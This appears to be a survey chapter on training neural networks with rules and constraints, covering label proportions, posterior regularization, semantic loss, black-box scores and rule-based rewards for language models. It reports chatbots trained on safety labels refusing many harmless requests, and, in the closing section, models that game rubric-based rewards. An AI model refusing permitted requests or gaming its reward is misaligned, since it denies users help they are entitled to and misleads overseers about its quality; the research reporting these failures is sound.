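The usual penalty in generalized expectation, $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,\bar p)$, is sensitive to noise in small batches because its gradient contains $g/\bar p$. If the true average is 0.3, equal to the target, and a batch happens to average 0.03, this ratio is 10 instead of 1. The gradient of the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,g)$, contains $\log(\bar p/g)$ instead, which is about −2.3 for the same batch when it should be 0. The reverse divergence should therefore work with smaller batches, but its penalty stays finite even if the model never predicts a class.

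**Larger batches** are the simplest remedy. In *Transfer Learning Between Related Tasks Using Expected Label Proportions*, Ben Noach and Goldberg (2019) trained networks to judge the opinion about each aspect of a restaurant, such as its food or its interior. They first used a classifier to label whole sentences. In sentences labelled positive, 93% of the aspects were positive, 6% negative and 1% neutral. In sentences labelled negative, 27% were positive, 70% negative and 3% neutral. Each training step drew a batch of sentence fragments from one of these groups and compared the network's average prediction with the group's proportions.

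Batches with fragments from five sentences gave low scores. Scores were better with 25 sentences but varied a lot between runs, and they began to stabilize with 100 sentences. Larger batches did slightly worse, which Ben Noach and Goldberg attribute to the general difficulty of training with large batches. Rare classes probably contribute to the problem with small batches. If 1% of fragments are neutral, 78% of random batches of 25 fragments contain none, compared with 37% of batches of 100 and 1% of batches of 450, the size used in the main experiments.

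The table shows results on the 2016 test set. BERT is a network that has already learned from a large amount of ordinary text.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, sentence labels only | 80.9 | 61.4 |
| LSTM, proportions | 88.1 | 68.6 |
| BERT, aspect labels only | 85.8 | 62.5 |
| BERT, sentence labels only | 84.5 | 65.5 |
| BERT, proportions | 89.5 | 70.9 |
| BERT, proportions, then aspect labels | 89.6 | 73.9 |

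The comparison with aspect labels alone favours the method, since the proportions came from those labels and the sentence classifier used 10,000 further labelled sentences. Training with the proportions still gave a macro-F1 5.3 points higher than BERT trained on those sentences. The method needed several groups. When Ben Noach and Goldberg put all fragments in one group with a single set of proportions, the network mostly predicted the majority class, and macro-F1 was 35.3.

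If the groups are small, each can be its own batch. *Co-training for Demographic Classification Using Deep Learning from Label Proportions* (2017) does this with a layer that averages the network's predictions over the batch. The average then covers the whole group, so it has no sampling error.

**Running averages** allow small batches. The program keeps an estimate $m$ of the full average and updates it after each batch:

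$$m\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,m+\beta\,\bar p_{\text{batch}}$$

The gradient then uses $g/m$ in place of $g/\bar p_{\text{batch}}$. With $\beta=0.1$, $m$ is about as steady as an average over 19 batches, so a batch of 25 behaves roughly like one of 475. However, $m$ includes predictions from older versions of the network. *Stochastic Compositional Gradient Descent* (2014) shows that such an average approaches the quantity it tracks as training goes on. *Optimal Momentum Methods for Stochastic Multilevel Compositional Optimization* (2026) deals with the harder case of several nested averages.

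The practical evidence comes from a different problem, fitting a network to counts from a protein-binding experiment. *Bayes-PD* (2026) has to estimate a total over the whole dataset from each batch. The plain batch estimate worked only when a batch held close to half the data, while a running average allowed learning with very small batches.

A rule about a single input avoids the bias because the total penalty is a sum over inputs. Most work on rules in neural networks uses such rules.

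### A teacher made from the student

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) adapted posterior regularization to neural networks in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*. At every training step, they project the network's predictions onto the rules and train the network to imitate the result. They call the projection $q$ the teacher and the network $p$ the student.

The rules use soft logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. "Not $A$" has the value $1-A$, and "$A$ or $B$" has the value $\min(A+B,1)$. If $r_l(x,y)$ is the truth value of rule $l$ and $\lambda_l$ is the confidence a person has in it, the projection is

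$$q(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p(y\mid x)\exp\Big(-\sum_l C\lambda_l\big(1-r_l(x,y)\big)\Big)$$

This is the familiar exponential form with the multipliers fixed in advance at $C\lambda_l$, so there is no search for them. The student then minimizes

$$(1-\pi)\,\ell(y_{\text{true}},p)+\pi\,\ell(q,p)$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss. The weight $\pi$ starts near zero, when the teacher is still poor, and grows during training.

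A truth value also makes the target easy to choose, since a rule should have the value 1. *Prior Knowledge Integration for Neural Machine Translation using Posterior Regularization* (2018) describes how hard this is for other features. Constraint features in translation are often real-valued scores, such as a measure of how well the output covers the source sentence, and it isn't clear what bound to put on their average.

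The main experiment classified film and product reviews as positive or negative. Under its rule, a whole sentence of the form "A but B", such as "the plot is thin, but the acting is superb", has the sentiment of B. If the network gives clause B a probability $b$ of being positive, the rule's truth value is $(1+b)/2$ for the label "positive" and $(2-b)/2$ for "negative".

Suppose the network gives the whole sentence a 0.4 probability of being positive and gives clause B a 0.9 probability. The rule's truth value is then 0.95 if the sentence is labelled positive and 0.55 if it is labelled negative. With $C=6$ and $\lambda=1$, the values used in the experiment, the projection multiplies the probability of "positive" by $e^{-0.3}$ and the probability of "negative" by $e^{-2.7}$. The odds of "positive" rise by a factor of 11, and its probability goes from 0.4 to 0.88.

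The rule relies on the network's prediction for B. If the network had given B a 0.1 probability of being positive, the projection would have moved the sentence just as strongly towards "negative".

Hu and colleagues reported 87.2% accuracy for the plain network on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences, compared with 88.8% for the student and 89.3% for the teacher. On two other review datasets, the teacher beat the plain network by 0.4 and 1.0 points. About 15% of the sentences in each dataset contain "but". The teacher's gain was larger, at 2.6 points, when only 5% of the training sentences had labels.

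They also trained a network to find names, using rules about which tags can follow one another. For example, the middle of an organization's name can't come directly after the first word of a person's name. The F1 score rose from 89.55 to 91.11 for the teacher but only to 89.80 for the student. The student tags each word almost independently, so it has the same trouble with this rule as the citation HMM does with the punctuation rule. The teacher can use dynamic programming to enforce the rule across neighbouring tags.

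Another rule was that names at matching places in a list usually belong to the same category. If "Juventus" is an organization, "Barcelona" in the next line probably is too. This rule links distant words, so computing the teacher's predictions required Gibbs sampling. The rule raised the teacher's score only to 91.18, but fewer than 2% of the names occur in lists.

### The same experiment with 100 random starts

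Hu and colleagues' sentiment results on the Treebank suggested that imitating the teacher was the important part. Projecting an ordinary trained network onto the rule gave 87.9% accuracy, lower than the student's accuracy without projection at prediction time.

Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, repeated the experiment with the original code and averaged the results over 100 random starts. Averaging was necessary because accuracy on this dataset varies widely with the random start. The plain network, trained on whole sentences only, ranged from 83.5% to 87.2%.

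| Training and prediction | All sentences | "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.7 | 80.3 |
| Imitation in training (the student) | 88.0 | 82.2 |
| Projection at prediction time | 88.7 | 89.6 |
| Both (the teacher) | 88.8 | 89.1 |

The projection gave most of the improvement. On the sentences the rule covers, it added 9.3 points, compared with 1.9 for imitation. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020) also reports that imitation transfers little to the student, and that turning the rules into input data gives better results.

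One likely reason is that the imitation used labelled sentences. In the example above, with a correct label of "positive" and $\pi=0.4$, the label alone gives a target of 1. Mixing in the teacher's 0.88 only lowers the target to 0.95, so the rule adds almost no new information. Unlabelled sentences leave more room for the rule to help. With labels on only 5% of the sentences, adding the rest as unlabelled text brought the teacher to 82.7%, compared with 81.5% for ordinary posterior regularization, which applied the rule only to the unlabelled text.

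Krishna and colleagues then replaced the network's word vectors with ELMo, whose vectors come from a language model and depend on the surrounding words. With training on whole sentences and no rule, this change raised accuracy on "A but B" sentences from 78.7% to 86.5%. Adding the projection raised it to 87.2%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The language model had apparently learned most of what the rule states, so it is worth checking whether a pretrained network already follows a rule before writing it.

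### Penalizing the chance of breaking a rule

A more direct approach is to add a penalty to the training loss and let backpropagation do the rest. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, use the probability that the output obeys the rule. Suppose a network has $n$ yes-or-no outputs with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. The semantic loss is

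$$-\log\sum_{y\ \text{obeys the rule}}\ \prod_{i:\,y_i=1}p_i\prod_{i:\,y_i=0}(1-p_i)$$

Take the rule "exactly one of three outputs is on", with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Three combinations obey it:

| Output that is on | Probability |
|---|---|
| First | $0.7\times0.8\times0.9=0.504$ |
| Second | $0.3\times0.2\times0.9=0.054$ |
| Third | $0.3\times0.8\times0.1=0.024$ |
| Total | $0.582$ |

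The loss is $-\log 0.582=0.541$. Its partial derivatives with respect to the three probabilities are $-0.79$, $0.67$ and $0.65$, so a training step raises the first probability and lowers the other two.

The semantic loss is stricter than an expectation constraint. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the expected number of outputs that are on already equals its target, and a penalty on that expectation would be zero. For a rule that every output must obey, the semantic loss is the exact Bayesian term that the three older methods approximate.

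The semantic loss also doesn't depend on how a person words the rule, whereas soft logic does. In soft logic, if $A$ has the truth value 0.4, then "$A$ or $A$" has the value 0.8, although the two statements mean the same thing. When Xu and colleagues tried to write "exactly one" in soft logic, one version had the value 1 for every prediction and another stayed close to 1, so neither could train a network.

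Their first experiments applied the "exactly one" rule to unlabelled pictures. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. Entropy regularization, which also rewards confident predictions, reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from that reward and not from the logic itself. On pictures of clothing, again with 100 labels, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 86.7%. When every label was available, the rule made no real difference.

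The other two experiments used rules about complete outputs. In one, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some edges missing, and the rule required its output to be a valid path. In the other, a network predicted how a person would rank four kinds of sushi, and the rule required a valid ranking.

| Task and training | Output entirely correct | Single decisions correct | Output obeys the rule |
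|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, labels only | 5.6% | 85.9% | 7.0% |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 28.5% | 83.1% | 69.9% |
| Rankings, labels only | 1.0% | 75.8% | 2.7% |
| Rankings, with semantic loss | 13.6% | 72.4% | 55.3% |

Individual decisions became slightly less accurate, but together they formed a valid path or ranking far more often. Most of the valid paths and rankings were still wrong, because the rule excludes impossible answers without identifying the right one.

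### Why counting gets hard

The sum in the semantic loss covers every output that obeys the rule, and computing it is known as weighted model counting. The grid's 24 edges can be switched on and off in 16.8 million ways. For an arbitrary logical rule, computing this sum is at least as hard as deciding whether any output obeys the rule, which is already the standard example of a hard problem.

Some rules have a shortcut. For "exactly one", a program can go through the outputs in order, tracking the probability that none is on so far and the probability that exactly one is. In the example, these are 0.3 and 0.7 after the first output and 0.24 and 0.62 after the second. After the third, the probability that exactly one is on is $0.62\times0.9+0.24\times0.1=0.582$, as before. This method takes one step per output.

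Xu and colleagues generalize the idea by compiling a rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications. For the circuit to be correct, the branches it adds must be mutually exclusive, so that it counts no combination of outputs twice, and the branches it multiplies must involve different outputs, so that their probabilities are independent. Once the circuit is built, computing the loss and its gradient takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

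But the circuit can become enormous. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, ten in 3.6 million and 20 in about $2.4\times10^{18}$. The sum over all these rankings is a matrix quantity called the permanent, and every known exact method for computing it takes exponential time. One-to-one word alignments have the same problem, which posterior regularization avoids by requiring the rule to hold only on average. A semantic loss keeps the rule exact, so the user has to find a small circuit or accept an approximation.

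### Rules for language models

The semantic loss also assumes that the outputs are independent given the input, which is false for a language model because each word depends on the words before it. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) proposed a local approximation. The method samples a text from the model, approximates the model's distribution around that text with independent choices for each position, and computes the semantic loss there. The paper applied it to solving Sudoku, finding paths and making a language model's output less toxic.

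Another way is to apply the rule to whole statements instead of words. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025), Calanzone, Teso and Vergari fine-tuned a language model on a set of facts and rules, using the probabilities it assigns to statements. The model became more consistent with the rules, and some of the improvement carried over to related facts outside the training set.

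An example shows why the facts are needed as well. Suppose a model gives "an albatross is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "an albatross is an animal" 0.6. The rule "every bird is an animal" fails only if the first statement is true and the second false, which has a probability of $0.9\times0.4=0.36$. The loss is $-\log0.64=0.45$. Raising the second probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.09. But lowering the first to 0.5 also cuts the loss, to 0.22, so the model can become more consistent by giving a true statement a lower probability.

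### A second network for the projection

Some neural models have no tractable posterior to project. Li and Rush (2020), in *Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation*, trained a network to describe a restaurant from a table of facts. They wanted each phrase to have a hidden label, or control state, recording which field of the table it describes. The network conditions each word and control state on everything before it, which makes the posterior over the states of a finished sentence intractable.

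Their solution is to train a second network, called an inference network, that takes the table and the sentence and outputs a distribution $q$ over the control states. Both networks train together to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y,z\mid x)]+H(q)-\lambda R(q)$$

Here $x$ is the table, $y$ the sentence and $z$ the control states. $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, and $R(q)$ penalizes broken constraints. The first two terms pull $q$ towards the first network's posterior, and the last pulls it towards the constraints, as in a penalized projection. The projection is amortized because one network learns to produce the solution for any input, which avoids solving a new problem for each.

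The inference network ends in a semi-Markov CRF, which scores whole phrases, so dynamic programming works for $q$, though not for the network that generates the text. Estimating the first term still requires samples from $q$, and the next section explains how to get a gradient from them.

The constraints come from literal matches between the sentence and the table. If the table has "Clare Hall" in the field "near", the phrase "Clare Hall" should have the state for "near". If $q$ gives it that state with probability 0.7, the penalty is 0.3. A second penalty applies when a phrase has a field's state without matching the field, and a third when a field's state doesn't appear exactly once. All three use only the probabilities of single phrases, so they decompose.

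On the development set, the BLEU score was 72.9 with these penalties, 69.1 without them and 69.4 when Li and Rush treated the matches as certain labels. Certain labels go wrong when two fields have the same value, because the program often has to commit to the wrong one. An ordinary network without control states scored 70.8. On the test set, the constrained system beat that network by only 0.8 points and scored 1.5 points below a specialized system without control states. Its main benefit was control, though it also scored 67.1 on the test set, compared with 59.8 for an earlier system with similar hidden states.

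With an amortized projection, $q$ can only be as good as the inference network, and a fixed $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee that $q$ meets the constraints. Literal matching also misses paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price below ten dollars.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-objects Generation with Amortized Structural Regularization*, used the same approach for pictures with several objects. Their constraints can be any function of $q$ with a usable gradient. When the only constraint was that the boxes around different objects shouldn't overlap, the network tended to draw one box around the whole picture and several tiny ones at the edge or outside it. The researchers had to add constraints to keep the boxes inside the picture and similar in size.

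### Right answers from wrong concepts

The tiny boxes reduced the penalty in an unintended way. A similar failure is harder to notice when the rule connects hidden concepts to a visible answer, because the model can reach the right answer from the wrong concepts. In 2023, Marconato, Teso and colleagues analysed such failures, called reasoning shortcuts, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

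Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and a fixed program adds them. The training data give only the sums, and every pair is either a 1 and a 4 or a 2 and a 3, so every sum is 5. A network that reads 1 as 2, 4 as 3, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 gets every training sum right. But given a 1 and a 3, it answers 6 instead of 4, because it reads them as 2 and 4.

The network can classify 1 as any digit from 0 to 5, as long as it classifies 4 as the digit that completes the sum. The same holds for 2 and 3, so there are 36 ways to get every training answer right, and only one of them classifies the digits correctly. Neither the semantic loss nor a projection can distinguish between them, because all 36 satisfy the rule perfectly.

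Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that confuses the two still stops whenever it should. But if someone reuses its concepts in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and kill them.

The proposed remedies remove some shortcuts but not others:

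- **More varied tasks.** Adding pairs of a 1 and a 3, with the sum 4, cuts the 36 solutions to five. Adding pairs of two 1s leaves only the correct one. This doesn't always work. If the rule only checks whether two binary symbols are equal, swapping 0 and 1 everywhere gives the same answers however much data there is.
- **Labels for some concepts.** In the example, labelling a few images of 1 and 2 is enough, provided that the network generalizes from them, because the sums then determine 3 and 4. In practice, a person has to know which concepts are ambiguous.
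- **Reconstruction.** The network must also be able to redraw the image from its concepts. This rules out reading two different digits as the same one. It doesn't rule out the solution above, which swaps digits without merging any.
- **Measuring the ambiguity.** A later method by Marconato and colleagues, called BEARS, trains several networks and encourages them to find different solutions. If they agree on the answer but disagree about a concept, the combined model gives that concept a low confidence. The shortcut remains, but a person can see where a few labels would help most.

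## When the knowledge is a black-box score

The semantic loss and most projections need a rule that a program can break into parts. A black-box score, such as the drawing overlap or the combined citation score described earlier, has no gradient and can't be broken down this way. Rooshenas and colleagues therefore argue that the three older constraint methods can't learn from such a score.

Rooshenas, Kamath and McCallum (2018) first made this complaint in *Training Structured Prediction Energy Networks with Indirect Supervision*. They argued that the older methods must run inference over the model's parts and the constraints' parts together, which is often too slow. They also argued that these methods can't use knowledge that doesn't come as a set of separate constraints. The first argument is sound, but the second is too strong.

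### What a black box takes away

The derivation of the projection in posterior regularization never assumed that the constraint feature splits into parts. It works for any score $R$. Since higher scores are better here, the exponent is positive:

$$q(y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda R(x,y)}}{Z(\lambda)}$$

To compare two outputs under this distribution, it is enough to run the scoring program once on each:

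$$\frac{q(y)}{q(y')}=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y'\mid x)}\,e^{\lambda(R(x,y)-R(x,y'))}$$

So the ideal distribution exists, and we can work out how strongly it favours one output over another. But it is hard to use, because the normalizer $Z(\lambda)$ is a sum over every possible output. The drawing task has ten trillion possible programs, so at a million programs a second, the sum would take about four months for one picture.

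Sampling is hard for a similar reason. Dynamic programming can draw a tagging one tag at a time because it computes the total weight of all the ways to finish a partial tagging, but a black box scores only finished outputs. A random walk over finished outputs needs only the ratio above. However, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, warn that such walks can be extremely slow and that it is hard to tell when they have run long enough.

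The third thing lost is the gradient. Backpropagation requires a measure of how the score responds to a small change in the output, and a program that executes drawing commands can't provide one.

Learning is still possible with a black-box score. Bellare and colleagues had already used Gibbs sampling for a count that didn't decompose. With a black-box score, using Gibbs sampling to redraw one citation tag takes 13 calls to the scoring program, and redrawing one slot of a drawing program takes 399. If all those calls return zero, the sampler draws from the original model.

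### Search without a normalizer

Constraint-driven learning avoids part of the problem because it needs only a good output, not a sum over all outputs. Its relabelling step looks for the $y$ that maximizes $\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda R(x,y)$. The normalizer is the same for every $y$, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen.

Ordinary beam search still doesn't fit, because it ranks partial taggings. Rooshenas and colleagues tested a version that works on complete ones. It starts from a random tagging, tries every tag at each token in order, and keeps the $K$ best complete taggings after each token. It repeats this sweep until the best taggings stop changing. For the 26 tokens of the Andersen reference and $K=10$, a sweep takes about 3,400 calls to the scoring program.

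This works if small changes usually affect the score. If nearly every output scores zero, the search has nothing to guide it. Constraint-driven learning also needs labelled examples to train its first model.

### Learning from sampled scores

Policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning, trains a model to produce outputs with a high average score. It needs samples from the model and their scores, but no gradient through $R$. The derivation uses the fact that $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$:

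$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_p[R]=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_p\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\big]$$

The program draws some outputs, scores them, and makes each one more probable in proportion to its score. Because the probabilities sum to one, $\mathbb{E}_p[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta]$ is zero, so we can subtract any constant $b$, called a baseline, from every score without changing the average gradient. Setting $b$ near the average score makes outputs that score above average more probable and the others less probable, which makes the gradient estimates less noisy.

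In a log-linear model, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the weight $\theta_k$ is $f_k-\mathbb{E}[f_k]$, so the derivative of the average score is $\mathrm{Cov}(R,f_k)$, where $R$ is the score. Generalized expectation uses the same covariance, with the score as the constraint feature. It can therefore learn from a black-box score if its objective is to raise the average score and it estimates the covariance from samples instead of calculating it exactly. This is policy gradient.

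Sampling fails when almost every sample scores zero. A valid drawing program contains three shapes and two operations, in one of two possible orders. Only about one random program in 9,000 meets this requirement, and the rest score zero. If a network starts with roughly equal probabilities and draws one program for each of 64 pictures, the batch has a 0.7% chance of containing at least one valid program. Otherwise every score is zero and the network learns nothing useful.

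Even the exact gradient is tiny at this point. Suppose one output scores 1, all others score 0, and the model gives the first a probability of $\varepsilon$. Then the derivative of the average score with respect to that output's logit is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$.

### Searching for a slightly better output

Rooshenas and colleagues combined search with learning. Their model is an energy network, which assigns a number, called the energy, to an input paired with a complete output. Training is meant to give the correct output the lowest energy. To predict, the program replaces each tag with a set of probabilities and adjusts them by gradient descent to lower the energy. Gradient descent works here because the energy is smooth, even though the score isn't.

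Each training step has three parts:

1. **Propose.** Predict an output $\hat y$ with the current network, adding some random noise.
2. **Search.** Change a random part of the output to a random value, and undo any change that lowers the score. Stop when the score has risen by more than a set margin, or when the budget of calls runs out.
3. **Compare.** If the search found an improved output $y^+$, train the network to give it a lower energy than $\hat y$. Otherwise skip this input until the next round.

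The loss for the third part is

$$\max\big(0,\ \alpha\,[R(y^+)-R(\hat y)]-E(\hat y)+E(y^+)\big)$$

Suppose the search raises the score from 0.30 to 0.45 and $\alpha=10$. The proposal's energy should then exceed the improved output's energy by at least $10 \times 0.15 = 1.5$. If the energies are 2.0 for the proposal and 1.2 for the improved output, the gap is 0.8 and the loss is $1.5 - 0.8 = 0.7$.

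The search only has to find something better than the network's latest guess, so it can be short. For the drawing task, each search could try at most 100 of ten trillion programs. At first most searches failed. Once they began to find valid programs, the network started to propose valid programs itself, and later searches tried fewer programs.

The 2018 method compared successive steps of the network's own prediction, without such a search, and trained the energy to rank them as the score did. On the drawing task, both steps were usually invalid programs that scored zero, so the method couldn't learn.

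### Citations with high scores and wrong tags

For the citation task, the researchers trained on 1,000 unlabelled references, using only the combined score from the 50 rules. The table gives the percentage of test tokens tagged correctly.

| Method | Knowledge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized expectation | One labelled reference and the true field proportions | 37.3 |
| Iterative beam search, $K=10$ | Rule score | 39.0 |
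| Policy gradient, baseline predicted by a linear model | Rule score | 47.9 |
| Energy network, 2018 ranking method | Rule score | 48.3 |
| Policy gradient, baseline from a running average | Rule score | 54.5 |
| Energy network, search-guided training | Rule score | 57.1 |

The first row isn't a fair comparison. An appendix to the search-guided paper describes generalized expectation as using human-written constraints, but the figure comes from the label-proportion experiments described earlier, which didn't use the 50 rules. The figure therefore can't show that generalized expectation makes worse use of the same knowledge. Policy gradient is the more informative comparison. The lead there is 2.6 points, less than the 6.6 points by which changing the baseline moved policy gradient's score.

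The researchers also used 100 labelled references to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the method did not work entirely without labels. Those labels would have been more useful as training data. The same kind of energy network reached 81.6% accuracy when trained on only 50 labelled references, and adding the unlabelled references and the rule score raised this to 82.9%. The score helped more when there were only five labelled references, raising accuracy from 53.0% to 65.5%.

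Constraint-driven learning reached 71.0% in 2007 with the same number of labels and only 11 rules, but Rooshenas and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison. The models and labelled samples differ, so the results don't settle which method is better, but they suggest that someone who wrote the rules should give them to the learner separately instead of combining them into a single score.

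With 300 labelled references, the energy network reached 91.0% when the score was its accuracy on the known labels, and 90.6% with the rule score. The gap between 57.1% and 91.0% is much larger than the gap between the best two methods without labels, so the rules were probably the main limit on accuracy.

The search results from 2018 point the same way. The scoring program subtracts points for broken rules, so higher scores are better.

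| Method | Average rule score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, 10 restarts | −4.92 | 22.6% |
| Greedy search, 1,000 restarts | −2.51 | 26.1% |
| Beam search, $K=2$ | −1.87 | 30.0% |
| Beam search, $K=10$ | −1.44 | 31.0% |
| Energy network | −20.33 | 47.1% |

Beam search obeyed the rules much better than the energy network but got many more tags wrong. Early in training, the network had an average score of −18.0 and an accuracy of 38%. Its accuracy later rose by nine points while its score fell slightly. In the later experiments, widening the beam from 5 to 10 more than doubled the running time but changed accuracy only from 39.3% to 39.0%.

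The exponential form helps to explain this. Searching only for the highest score drops the factor $p(y\mid x)$, which in the older methods keeps the output close to taggings that a trained model rates as probable. Fifty rules leave many wrong taggings unpenalized, and a search that treats each reference separately can return any of them. An energy network uses the same weights for all references, so it probably favours patterns that hold across many references.

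### When the score is exact

The researchers also tested search-guided training with scores that directly measure the desired result. In one task, the model chose several labels for each document, and the score was the F1 between its choices and the true labels. The training program could query this score but had no access to the labels. On two datasets with 159 and 208 possible labels, the energy network reached F1 scores of 44.0 and 38.4. A similar network trained directly on the labels reached 44.7 and 37.1.

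The drawing task had 1,400 training pictures without their programs. The score was the area shared by the two drawings divided by the total area they cover. The table gives the average score on 300 test pictures.

| Method | Overlap | Time to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative beam search, $K=5$ | 24.6% | 65 minutes |
| Iterative beam search, $K=20$ | 43.1% | 10.8 hours |
| Neural parser trained with policy gradient | 32.4% | under a second |
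| Energy network, search-guided training | 56.3% | under a second |

The same neural parser reached 60.0% when it trained on the correct programs, so search-guided training achieved most of the gain available from training on them. Wider search also helped here, because a drawing with more overlap is a better answer, whereas a tagging that breaks fewer citation rules may not be.

### The same formula in language models

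Language models often learn from a black-box score too, such as a number from another model that rates finished answers. Training on the score alone tends to produce strange text, so a common objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model $p_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the new model. To find the best one, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

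Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]/\beta+\log Z$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimum is the projection from posterior regularization with the multiplier fixed at $\lambda=1/\beta$. *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning* (Hu and Xing, 2023) presents posterior regularization and reinforcement learning as special cases of one objective.

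The value of $\beta$ strongly affects how often the trained model gives high-scoring answers. Suppose one in 1,000 of the original model's answers scores 1 and the rest score 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the odds of an answer scoring 1 rise by a factor of 7.4, but answers that score 1 are still under 1% of the total. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and these answers make up 96% of the total.

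### Asking for an average instead of a high score

A user who chooses $\beta$ directly has little idea how often the model will satisfy the rule. Khalifa and colleagues instead let the user set the average value of each constraint feature, as in posterior regularization. For example, a user can require every text to be about sport, or half of a model's biographies to be about women. The features can be black boxes, since the method only needs their values on finished texts.

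The first stage finds the multiplier $\lambda$. It samples texts from the original model, gives each a weight of $e^{\lambda\phi}$, and adjusts $\lambda$ until the weighted average of $\phi$ meets the target. In the paper's experiment, about 7.4% of the original model's biographies were about women. To reach 50%, each of these needs 12.5 times the weight of each of the others, so $\lambda=\ln 12.5\approx2.5$.

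The second stage trains a model to produce texts with those probabilities. It draws texts from a helper distribution $h$ and updates the model with

$$\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\lambda\phi(y)}}{h(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

At first the helper $h$ is the original model. When the new model gets closer than $h$ to the target distribution, it replaces $h$. This update makes the model imitate the whole target distribution, whereas policy gradient would push it towards the highest-scoring texts.

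Only the first stage comes close to meeting the targets exactly. After training, about 36% of the biographies were about women, well short of the 50% target. When the researchers asked for 40% of biographies to be about scientists and 40% about artists, the share about scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20%, and the share about artists rose from about 10% to 31.6%.

They also compared the method with reinforcement learning on 17 tasks, such as using a given word or writing something very positive. Rewarding only the constraint produced phrases like "high quality performance high quality performance product". Adding a KL penalty helped, but on the positive-text task two sentences still made up about 80% of 10,000 samples. The formula for $\pi^*$ doesn't explain this repetition, since $\pi^*$ keeps the original probability ratio between any two texts with the same score, so training must have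 stopped far from the optimum.

Khalifa and colleagues' models stayed closer to the original and wrote more varied text, although some of their texts still broke the constraint.

### Written rules as rewards

A language model can also read an answer and judge whether it follows a rule stated in ordinary words. This lets people score qualities that a short program can't check. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used it at OpenAI to control how a chatbot refuses harmful requests. They broke their policy into yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response contains judgmental language". For each statement, a grading model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that it is true, and the total reward is

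$$R(x,y)=R_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ is an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. The reward splits by rule, but each $\phi_i$ still depends on the whole answer, so it isn't decomposable in the sense that dynamic programming needs.

The weights come from ranked examples. For each request, a language model wrote one ideal answer, two flawed ones and one unacceptable one, and training chose weights that put every better answer at least one point ahead of every worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a judgmental refusal 2.0 and an ideal refusal 1.5. If the grader's probability of "judgmental" is 0.9 for the first and 0.05 for the second, a weight of −2 on that probability changes the totals to 0.2 and 1.4, putting the ideal refusal 1.2 points ahead.

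People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. Team members then judged the trained models without knowing which was which.

| Training | Safe answers | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave a better balance between avoiding unsafe answers and answering harmless requests, though the model trained on human labels was safer. That model gave no unsafe answers but refused many harmless requests, partly because the labelled data had too few examples of refusals with low ratings. The first model trained on this data refused every harmless request in the test set, and the researchers corrected the gap before the comparison above.

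The method also depends on a good grader. The largest grading model was right about 93.6% of the statements, the next largest about 74.8%.

### Rubrics, and models that game them

From 2025, researchers extended the idea to medicine, science and other subjects where no program can check an answer. A rubric lists criteria for one question, such as "mentions that the drug can harm the kidneys". A language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that is met. Training usually samples several answers to each question and compares each score with the group's average, which serves as the baseline for policy gradient. If all the answers to a question score the same, the model learns nothing from it.

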